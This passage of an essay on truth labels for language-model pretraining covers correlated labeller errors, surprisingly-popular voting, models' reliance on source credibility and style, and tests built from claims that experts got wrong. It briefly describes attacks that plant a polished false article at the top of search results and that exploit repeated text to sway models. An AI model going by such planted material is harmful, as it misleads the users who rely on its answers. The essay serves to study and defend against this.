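where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each labeller accepts. The hypothetical checker from the earlier section accepts 20% of false claims. Two such checkers with independent errors would both accept 4%. At a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues measured, they would both accept 8.8%.

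Choosing models from different companies made little difference. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate rose slightly. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. However, half the claims in these tests were false, far more than in ordinary text.

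Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no correct labels. The developer asks both labellers about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both labellers accept both statements, they must share an error. But a labeller who trusts the guidebooks will accept the claim that the bridge is Roman and reject the claim that it isn't. Those answers are consistent, so the check won't detect the error if the guidebooks are wrong.

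### Goldman on choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson can do when experts disagree on a question the layperson can't judge. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts' expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

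Goldman argued that numbers alone can mean very little. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru says. Once someone knows the guru's opinion, hearing the same opinion from a thousand followers adds nothing, because they would have repeated it whether it was true or false. Another person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person would have been more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. In terms of probability, the following ratio has to be greater than 1:

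P(B agrees | A asserts the claim and it is true) / P(B agrees | A asserts the claim and it is false)

A guidebook author who copies another guidebook has a ratio of 1. An author who also visited the archive would probably have noticed a wrong date, so that author's agreement adds some evidence even if most of the text comes from the earlier guidebook. Someone who does no original research but chooses carefully whom to believe can also add some evidence.

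Goldman's other kinds of evidence give a labeller more to use than a count of pages. The builder's accounts provide an argument for 1790 that a non-historian can follow. A town that sells Roman souvenirs has a financial interest in the older date. A source's past record is especially useful, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens.

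### Answers that are more popular than expected

A minority sometimes knows something the majority doesn't. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find such cases without knowing the correct answer. They asked each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people would answer. They then selected the answer that got more votes than people had predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

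Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. The people who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect most others to say yes. The predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, so the method chooses "no", which is correct.

The theory behind it compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. A simple majority would choose "yes" in both worlds. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than they predicted.

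Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. This was partly because people predicted close votes on the general knowledge questions, which gave the method little chance to overturn the majority.

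It could work for the bridge. Suppose 80% of townspeople say it is Roman and 20% say it dates from 1790, but on average they predict that 94% will say Roman. "1790" then wins because it gets 20% of the votes instead of the expected 6%.

The same rule can favour a fringe belief. If 3% of people accept a conspiracy theory and people predict, on average, that 1% do, the theory is surprisingly popular. The proof assumes that people predict well, but they may not do so for beliefs they rarely encounter. The method also can't find an answer if nobody in the group has the evidence for it, and Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that it will fail if the available evidence is misleading.

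*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method does no better than majority voting when applied to language models, because models have less of the shared bias that it corrects. The paper proposes an "inverse" version, which did better than majority voting in its experiments. But the main analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. It also estimates the models' predictions from how often they agree across many questions, so it cannot identify which answer is a popular mistake on a given question. The result is therefore weak evidence about misconceptions like the one about the Roman bridge.

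A closer copy of the original method would ask each labelling model for its own verdict and for the verdict it expects from the others. The models would still need different evidence. If they had all read the guidebooks but not the archive, there would be no informed minority for the method to find.

### When to follow the consensus

Following the consensus is reasonable for most claims. People rarely dispute that a bridge is made of stone, and many of the people who say it is stone have seen it. Someone who rejects a widely accepted claim is more often wrong than right, so a labeller needs good evidence before siding with the dissenter.

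A checker must be very accurate to improve on a good consensus. Suppose reliable sources agree on 1,000 claims and are wrong about 20 of them. A labeller who follows the sources makes 20 errors. If the developer lets the hypothetical checker overrule the sources, it will correct 16 of those errors but reject 98 true claims, so the labels will contain 102 errors.

It also matters whose consensus the labels reflect. Most people may believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, but neuroscientists don't. Labels based on specialists' views could therefore correct many popular misconceptions, including much of what TruthfulQA tests, without going beyond expert opinion. Correcting such misconceptions may be the most valuable thing truth labels can realistically do.

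The case against labelling by consensus is that consensus fails on the claims where an independent judgement would be most useful. Pretraining already teaches a model the majority view, so a label that repeats it adds little. A new discovery begins as a minority opinion, and one influential error can spread through thousands of pages. Trott also wanted the "true" label to guide a very capable AI. Such a system might reach correct conclusions that no expert has reached, and a label that means "experts agree" would discourage it from stating them.

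A developer can keep most of the benefit of consensus by counting separate lines of evidence instead of pages. Fifty guidebooks that copied a building's date from the same Victorian pamphlet would then count once. If the builder's accounts give a different date, the labeller should examine them, and label both dates "unknown" until somebody has.

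## Truth or credible style

A model can predict many truth labels from writing style alone. Encyclopedias are more accurate than forums and also read differently, so a model that detects encyclopedic prose can label its claims "true" and usually be right. In experiments, language models changed their answers when researchers changed only a source's name or the way it presented its claim.

### What style alone can predict

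Suppose a developer labels 100 passages, half from encyclopedias and half from forums. They mark 90% of the encyclopedia passages and 50% of the forum posts as "true".

| | Labelled "true" | Labelled "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic passages | 45 | 5 |
| Forum posts | 25 | 25 |

A model that recognises only the style should give an encyclopedic passage a 90% chance of being "true" and a forum post a 50% chance. If it must choose one label for each passage, it gets 45 encyclopedic passages and 25 forum posts right, or 70% overall. A program that always answers "true" also gets 70%, so recognising style does not improve accuracy here.

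Pretraining, however, rewards accurate probabilities. Without the style, the uncertainty about a label is the binary entropy *H*(0.7), or 0.88 bits. With it, the average uncertainty is

½ *H*(0.9) + ½ *H*(0.5) ≈ ½ × 0.47 + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.73 bits

Style therefore removes about a sixth of the uncertainty about the label, and knowledge of the claims could remove the rest. Style also ranks a random "true" passage above a random "false" one 74% of the time, counting ties as half. If only 10% of the forum posts were "true", style would predict 90% of the labels correctly, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty that knowledge of the claims could remove.

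A model is likely to learn the style rule first, because it helps with every passage, whereas learning when a bridge was built helps only with passages about that bridge. The model can still use the facts it has learned, but for an obscure claim it has none, so it relies on style, much as the classifiers that saw no evidence did in the fact-checking tests. The problem is worse if the labeller also judges by style, because the style rule then matches the labeller's mistakes as well.

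The shortcut also affects what a model writes. Encyclopedic passages make up half of this collection but 64% of the passages labelled "true", so starting the output with "True:" makes encyclopedic prose more likely, whether or not its claims are true.

### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well language models filter out untrustworthy sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already know the answers. GPT-4o then wrote documents about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, each with a matching web address. In one pair, the encyclopedia article puts a federal institute's budget at $11 billion, while the fan fiction puts it at $9.5 billion.

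The test has three tasks:

- Ignoring dubious sources: only an untrustworthy document answers the question, and the model should decline to answer.
- Resolving contradictions: a reliable document and an unreliable one disagree, and the model should give the reliable one's answer.
- Active filtering: the model summarises a subject from a reliable document and an unreliable one, and should leave out facts that appear only in the unreliable one.

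The prompt for each task included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give the reliable answer | Used the fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
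| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

All except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning seems to help because the model can write down a judgement of each source and refer back to it. The benefit was clearest when two documents disagreed. It was less consistent in the summaries, where Gemini did best but o3 used the fan fiction more often than GPT-4o did.

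The models could identify the better source when asked directly, but they often failed to apply that judgement. In one case, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each matching a Reuters report with an article on the same subject from an unreliable site. They inserted a harmless detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, that differed between the two. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version in 28.8% of cases, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents. Gemini's error rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, although when it erred it usually answered "I don't know" rather than giving the wrong detail. Error rates probably rose because both articles in a pair are written as news, so their style is a weaker clue to which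 one is reliable.

The "correct" shirt colour was the one inserted into the Reuters article. A model that always chose the answer in the more respectable document would score perfectly on these pairs, so they measure how well models use credibility cues. They can't show whether a model would detect an error in a respectable source.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the weakness begins in pretraining. Models are trained on documents with no record of their source, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by surface style. They also rarely see two documents on the same subject together, which makes contradictions harder to detect. Ahdritz and Kleiman propose conditional pretraining with information such as web addresses as a possible remedy, but did not test it. In the MeCo experiments, random strings worked about as well as real addresses, so a model given addresses would probably still have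 to learn from the documents which sites are reliable.

### Results on newer models

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. After each model answered, they told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, then asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them.

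A site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models changed their answers. When the question and the suggested figure were the same, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence, which was still very little. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing sources.

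The researchers then had the models rate each site before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones, so the models partly misjudged the sites. The models also made limited use of their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with the size of the change. Better knowledge of sources would therefore solve only part of the problem.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) examined a subtler cue, the appearance of statistical care. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the other three. The researchers varied how that source presented its estimate, sometimes adding a description of its method and sometimes statistics as well.

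Some of the statistics were impossible. In one case, a survey of 2,400 customers put the share at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The standard formula gives a width of about 3.5 points:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

Adding valid statistics made the source more influential, and adding impossible ones had about 74% of that effect. Yet each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed the narrow interval by itself. In one chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still moved its estimate most of the way to the dissenting figure.

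Jargon from the wrong field gave the source almost no extra influence on the models, so their answers depended partly on what the method was, not only on whether it sounded technical.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it made models sceptical of valid and invalid statistics alike, but their figures for some models are more encouraging. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), the checklist lowered Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so the model's added scepticism was partly selective. However, a labeller wouldn't normally know in advance which errors to list.

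### Changing only the source

A fairer test of a source's influence changes only the name attached to the information. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. Presenting the information in tables kept prose style from favouring either version. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

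Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both of these to private individuals and social media accounts. But when a social media account supplied the same table twice, all the models preferred its answer to the government agency's. Naming two accounts above a single copy of the table did not have this effect. The models responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people who supported it, which is a concern for a corpus with many copied pages.

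*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of stories with the same meaning, each under a different real news outlet's name, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models in particular strongly favoured certain outlets. The researchers then had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 real events. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

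These strong preferences are compatible with the tiny effect that Ashkinaze and colleagues found, because the tasks differed. Schuster's and Khan's teams made models choose between versions that were equally plausible or had the same meaning, so the source was almost the only difference. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' task, the models had already answered a numerical question, so they had their own answers to weigh against the source's.

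Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran the experiment closest to truth labelling, reported in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave claim checkers evidence from web pages marked as high or low trust, then swapped the marks without changing the evidence or the sources' names. In their view, the marks may affect the checker's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but the verdict should depend on what the evidence states.

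Confidence and requests for more evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from the Qwen3 models, and up to 50% of those from a checker called Veri-R1. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which is defensible if the only evidence comes from untrustworthy sites. Others were reversals. For example, raising the trust mark on a single Facebook post changed the verdict on a claim about social distancing at a funeral from "supported" to "refuted", with 95% confidence both times.

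Training the checkers on correct verdicts did not remove the problem. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning raised the share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, although trust marks were not part of the reward. The model may have learned to treat a low-trust mark as a sign of falsehood, because every training claim that came with a low-trust source was false. However, training on the same claims had no consistent effect on a model half that size.

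### When a cue is good evidence

Style and source do carry information about whether a claim is true. A reader who can't check a claim has good reason to trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous post. Models' preferences often reflect this. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when it was about medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision.

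Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed a vision-language model screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight news outlets. Its credibility scores correlated with professional ratings at 0.88, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. When a respected name appeared above an article full of warning signs, the name affected the score more than the content did. But the researchers had asked whether the *source* was credible, and the name is proper evidence of that. It would be a mistake to treat the score as a judgement of each claim in the article.

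Like another person's agreement, a cue is evidence of truth only if it is more common in true claims than in false ones. In the 100-passage example, encyclopedic style appears in 64% of the true passages and 17% of the false ones, so it is about 3.9 times as common in the true ones. It raises the odds that a passage is true from 7:3 to 9:1.

That ratio can fall sharply when falsehoods become easy to write in the same style. A convincing fake encyclopedia entry used to take time and skill, but a language model can now produce one as easily as a forum post. If someone adds 40 false passages in encyclopedic style to the original 50, only 45 of the 90 will be true, no better than the forum. A model that learned from the original passages would still give each new one a 90% chance of being true. The model's own writing has the same problem, because it can put any claim into any style.

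References are an unreliable sign of truth if nobody opens them. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that an invented reference looks exactly like a real one, so readers have to check it like any other content. Vocabulary is also unreliable, because a false or meaningless claim can easily use expert terms. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models rate the credibility of meaningless New Age statements attributed to a spiritual leader or a physicist. Most rated them as more credible coming from the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with words such as "entropy", most models favoured the physicist, although the statements were still meaningless.

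In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a set of artificial websites and put one convincing false article, with invented statistics or studies, at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could keep searching and the truthful articles were still available. The top position may account for some of the fall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style. But comparing sources would often have exposed the false claim, because usually only one article supported it while several independent articles supported the truth.

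Independent support is harder to fake than polish, although someone who controls many websites can imitate it. A record of correct predictions is even harder to fake, and models can use such records. Guan gave six models the past forecasts of two villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six trusted the better forecaster's new predictions about the river more, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale.

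A source's name is reliable only to the extent that someone has checked who is using it. A developer who collected a page directly from a newspaper's website can be fairly sure of its source, but a copied logo or a similar account name is weak evidence. When no labeller can check a claim, a good source is a legitimate reason to assign the claim a higher probability. The label should then record that this probability rests on the source alone, so that it can be replaced if someone later checks the claim.

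### Separating style from truth in the labels

One remedy is to remove the style before anyone assigns a label. A language model rewrites each claim in the same plain wording, without its source, and the labeller sees only that version, so polished prose can't sway them. But if the developer then trains a model on the original passages with these labels, that model can still learn to predict the labels from style. Style predicts even perfect labels, because encyclopedias really are more accurate.

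To remove the shortcut from training, the developer also has to train on passages that restate the encyclopedic claims in forum style and the forum claims in encyclopedic style. In the example, 70% of the passages in each style would then be true, so style would provide no information about the label.

The same model should rewrite true and false claims with the same instructions, or traces of the rewriting will give the trained model a new shortcut for predicting the labels. Somebody also has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the claims. A model that turns a forum rumour into an encyclopedia entry might drop "some people say" or correct the error, which would make the original label wrong.

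An easier remedy is to balance the labels within each source. In the example, the developer could keep labels on only 5 of the 45 true encyclopedic passages and mark the other 40 "unknown". Half of the labelled passages from each source would then be true. The developer could instead count each false encyclopedic passage nine times as heavily as a true one. With either method, the developer must correct the model's probabilities afterwards, because the balanced labels no longer reflect how common falsehoods are. Neither method removes differences within a source, such as those between careful and careless forum posts.

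Balancing can magnify the labeller's mistakes. If 10 of 100 encyclopedic claims are false, the hypothetical checker described earlier would flag 8 of them along with 9 true ones. More than half of the "false" labels would be wrong, and giving those labels extra weight would make the model learn more from the errors. The developer should therefore check the flagged claims again before balancing.

The third remedy is to swap the source information during training. Su and colleagues trained a checker on each claim twice, once with the original trust marks and once with the high and low marks exchanged, and rewarded the same verdict both times. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy, although the model's confidence still responded to the marks. The improvement also held when the researchers removed the marks, a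 condition the training had not included.

The gain was small. The training did not reduce complete reversals and had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues used only 311 claims and 25 training steps, so a longer run might do better. They also suggest using training claims in which trust marks and verdicts are unrelated, which is another form of balancing.

In pretraining, a developer could put the same passage under two web addresses and give it the same truth label each time. Using real addresses would teach the model false facts about who published what. Using invented ones would avoid that, but the model might learn to ignore invented addresses and still defer to famous names. Schuster and colleagues found a little evidence that such training carries over to other kinds of source. They used invented newspapers and private individuals to train a model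 not to be swayed by repetition, and the effect extended to government agencies and social media accounts. Those sources were invented too, so the result doesn't show whether the training would work on names the model already knows.

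## Testing what the labels taught

Most test claims can't show what a model learned from truth labels, because the true ones are also widely accepted and usually appear in respectable prose. A better test uses claims for which truth, acceptance and style don't go together, such as true claims that most people reject. It also compares the model with models trained on other labels, since a model can tell many true claims from false ones without any truth labels.

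### Eight kinds of passage

Each test claim is true or false, and most sources either accept or reject it. Writing every claim in both a credible and a careless style gives eight kinds of passage. The table uses four claims about the hypothetical bridge and shows the verdicts of models that have each learned one lesson perfectly.

| Claim | Style | Truth-tracking | Consensus-following | Credibility cues |
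|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is made of stone (true, accepted) | Credible | True | True | True |
| It is made of stone (true, accepted) | Careless | True | True | False |
| It dates from 1790 (true, rejected) | Credible | True | False | True |
| It dates from 1790 (true, rejected) | Careless | True | False | False |
| It is Roman (false, accepted) | Credible | False | True | True |
| It is Roman (false, accepted) | Careless | False | True | False |
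| It is made of iron (false, rejected) | Credible | False | False | True |
| It is made of iron (false, rejected) | Careless | False | False | False |

No two columns match, so the developer can tell from the pattern of verdicts what the labels taught the model. The developer has to keep the test claims marked "unknown" in the training corpus, along with anything that gives away their labels. To decide whether "most sources" accept a claim, the developer should count pages in that corpus, because the model learned from those sources.

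Getting a verdict takes some care. If labels come before the text in training, the model never learns to read a claim and then write its label. The developer can instead measure how probable the model finds the passage after each label:

odds of "true" = P(passage | "True:") / P(passage | "False:") × P("True:") / P("False:")

If the passage is three times as probable after "True:" as after "False:", and the two labels are equally common, the model gives it a 75% chance of being true.

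A model trained without labels can't be tested this way. To compare models, the developer should ask all of them the same question, "Is this true or false?", after a few worked examples. These should be obvious claims in plain wording, because examples such as the bridge's date would show the model which lesson to apply. For claims with many wrong versions, such as dates, Krestnikov's method of adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers avoids exaggerating the model's preference for the right one.

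### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model trained on truth labels judges these shares of the passages "true" (the figures are invented):

| Claims | Credible style | Careless style |
|---|---|---|
| True, accepted | 96% | 84% |
| True, rejected | 52% | 34% |
| False, accepted | 80% | 62% |
| False, rejected | 22% | 10% |

An ordinary test might contain only accepted truths in good prose and rejected falsehoods in bad prose. The model would get 96% of the truths and 90% of the falsehoods right, and its developer might conclude that the labels had taught it to tell truth from falsehood.

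The full table leads to a different conclusion. Averaging the cells gives the influence of each property:

- Truth: the model accepts 66.5% of true passages and 43.5% of false ones, a difference of 23 points.
- Consensus: it accepts 80.5% of passages whose claims most sources accept and 29.5% of the others, a difference of 51 points.
- Style: it accepts 62.5% of credible passages and 47.5% of careless ones, a difference of 15 points.

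Consensus therefore influences the model more than twice as much as truth does. When the two conflict, the model usually follows consensus. It classifies 71% of the popular falsehoods as true, but only 43% of the unpopular truths.

Truth still has some effect on which claims the model accepts. Among claims that most sources reject, it accepts 43% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones, so it must be using something besides popularity and style. It might have weighed the evidence or learned to follow a minority of sources, such as specialists, who are usually right. Only tests on claims that the specialists also got wrong can distinguish these explanations.

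The test also has to be large. Suppose a model really accepts 50% of one group of claims and 60% of another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 390 claims in each group. The standard approximation is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

and a slightly more exact formula gives 388. A difference of five points would take about four times as many. Two versions of one claim in different styles don't count as two claims here, because the model's verdicts on them are related. The developer therefore needs about 390 truths that most sources reject, and these are by far the hardest to find.

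### Claims that experts got wrong

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof checker can settle what is true. Take 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and the refutation came with a proof in Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the result.

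The record of what specialists had believed is unusually good because it was written before the refutation, which makes it better evidence of consensus than anyone's later memory. Gasarch wrote down several common beliefs and the reasons for them about two years earlier, and published the document after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch described the hypothesis as "widely believed", mainly because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. Two other beliefs in the document, about the time needed to find three numbers that sum to zero and to find shortest paths in a network, were overturned in the same month.

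Another example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power ω for which multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>ω</sup> arithmetic operations. By 2024 the best known methods had reached an exponent of about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The Lean proof covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also allows division.

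Small changes in wording can alter the correct verdict on such claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some *c* above zero | False | The new algorithm is faster on large enough inputs |
| The new algorithm solves practical 3-SAT problems faster | False | It only tries every combination on inputs of any realistic size |
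| Every algorithm for the travelling salesman problem takes exponential time | Unknown | The refutation gives nothing new for this problem |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication, counting arithmetic operations, is 2 | False | It is 9/4 |
| No Boolean circuit can multiply matrices in fewer than about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps | Unknown | The proof covers arithmetic operations, not operations on single bits |

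Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes any practical problem. Gasarch points out the limit on Boolean circuits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

The test also needs expert expectations that turned out to be right, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting whatever experts believed. Gasarch had also favoured the Unique Games Conjecture, another claim about which problems are hard, and OpenAI proved it. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the proof was among 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in one night. A developer could select the results with Lean proofs and search older papers for what specialists had expected.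 This would probably yield far fewer than 390 reversals.

The history of science has examples outside mathematics. In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren correctly argued that a bacterium was a common cause.

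### What the model could have known

These claims are useful only if the model's training text predates the reversal. Today's textbooks accept that continents move, so a model trained on them can give the right answer by following the consensus. A test on continental drift needs text from before the 1960s, which may be enough to train only a fairly small model. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the text must end before October 2026. For the matrix exponent, it should end before late September, when OpenAI's first improved bound began to change what people expected.

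The labels must not reveal the reversal either. If a labeller in 2026 marks Wegener's arguments for continental drift in a 1930 journal as "true", the label gives the model the answer. The developer should also search the corpus for text that reveals the reversal, because websites often update old pages without changing the date.

With these precautions, a wrong answer isn't necessarily a failure. In 2024 the evidence favoured the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a careful reader would have thought it probably true. That was also the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because it was the most probable one given what the reader knew.

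Widespread belief in a claim can reduce the evidence available against it. After an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that human progress had probably suffered because people believed the conjecture. If few people look for a counterexample, a model's training text will contain little to suggest that one exists.

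A fairer test scores the model's probabilities over many expert beliefs. Suppose experts are 90% sure of each of 100 conjectures, and 10 turn out to be false. A model that gives every conjecture a 90% chance of being true has an average squared error of 0.09, and one that is certain of them all scores 0.10. A model that gives the 10 false ones a 50% chance and the others 95% scores about 0.03. That result would show that the model's probabilities separated the weaker expert beliefs from the stronger ones, even though none was below 50%.

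The developer can also supply the missing evidence in the prompt, without mentioning who accepts it. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this could be the refutation, and for continental drift, a description of the matching bands of magnetised rock on either side of ocean ridges. The developer should also test an altered version of each, with an invalid step in the refutation or bands that don't match. A model that changes its verdict for both the original and altered versions is responding to the appearance of evidence.

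The bridge differs because the builder's accounts could be in the training text, outnumbered by guidebooks, so a model that tracked truth could be expected to get the date right. Developers can create as many such cases as they need by adding documents about invented towns to the corpus before training. For each town, many guidebooks would repeat one date and a single set of accounts would imply another. Some towns should have accurate guidebooks, so that a model can't pass by always distrusting them. Developers could draw the 390 claims from these towns, then use the real reversals to test whether the result extends beyond them.

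### Whether a correct verdict holds up

A model can give the right verdict but change it under slight pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

The researchers also wrote roughly eight related questions for each fact in a larger collection. The model's answers were more stable on facts whose related questions it answered well. In a milder test of peer pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts whose related questions it answered best, and by 28.8 points on the 35% whose related questions it answered worst.

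The same methods can test truth labels. After the model dates the bridge to 1790, the developer can ask whether the bridge is older than the town's medieval church and whether it belongs on a tour of Roman ruins, since a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Then several simulated users can insist that the bridge is Roman. If the model gives up the date without new evidence, it is following the consensus in its prompt, whatever it learned from the corpus.

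### Control models

The eight-cell test measures how a model behaves, but the model might have behaved the same way without truth labels. To find out, the developer trains control models on the same text in the same way and changes only the labels.

| Labels in the control model | What a better result with the real labels rules out |
|---|---|
| None | That ordinary pretraining produced the whole result |
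| The real labels, shuffled among passages | That adding any labels to the text would have the same effect |
| Labels from a style classifier | That labels carrying only style would do as well |
| Labels from a popularity count | That labels carrying only majority opinion would do as well |

For the style labels, the developer trains a classifier to predict the real labels from passages with names, numbers and technical terms removed. For the popularity labels, a program counts how many pages assert each claim and how many contradict it, then marks the more common version "true". Every set of labels should contain the same proportions of "true", "false" and "unknown" as the real set.

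Shuffling labels among passages also breaks up the groups of similar text that made random strings useful in the MeCo experiments. The developer can test whether grouping alone is enough by training another model with one arbitrary label for each website.

Suppose the earlier model and its controls give these results, which are also invented. Each figure is a difference in percentage points, calculated as in the worked diagnosis.

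| Labels | Influence of truth | Influence of consensus | Influence of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 23 | 51 | 15 |
| None | 20 | 48 | 12 |
| Shuffled | 20 | 49 | 12 |
| Style classifier | 18 | 44 | 33 |
| Popularity count | 22 | 57 | 13 |

Truth had a 23-point influence with the real labels, but 20 of those points were there without any labels. The popularity count, which involves no fact-checking, added two points, almost as many as the three added by the real labels. So these results are not good evidence that the real labels taught the model to track truth. The evidence would be strong if the influence had been 45 points with the real labels and about 20 otherwise.

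Small differences may be due to chance, so the developer should train each model several times from different random starting points. Because of the switching that Wen and colleagues observed, the developer should also test several snapshots from each run. All this is practical with models as small as Korbak and colleagues', but a small model may not learn enough facts to show any benefit. The developer should therefore repeat the most important comparison, between real labels and none, with a larger model.

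The developer should also have the labeller judge the test claims. If the labeller gets an unpopular truth wrong and the model gets it right, the model can't simply be predicting what the labeller would say.

### Reading truth from a model's internal states

Probes read a model's internal activations instead of its answers, but they can still learn something other than truth. Developers usually train a probe on easy claims, where the true claims also tend to be the popular ones and sometimes share a topic. If most of the true claims are about geography and most of the false ones about medicine, the probe can score well by recognising geography. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* showed that a signal that generalises across topics can arise from the way true statements occur together in training text, so even that signal may track agreement among sources.

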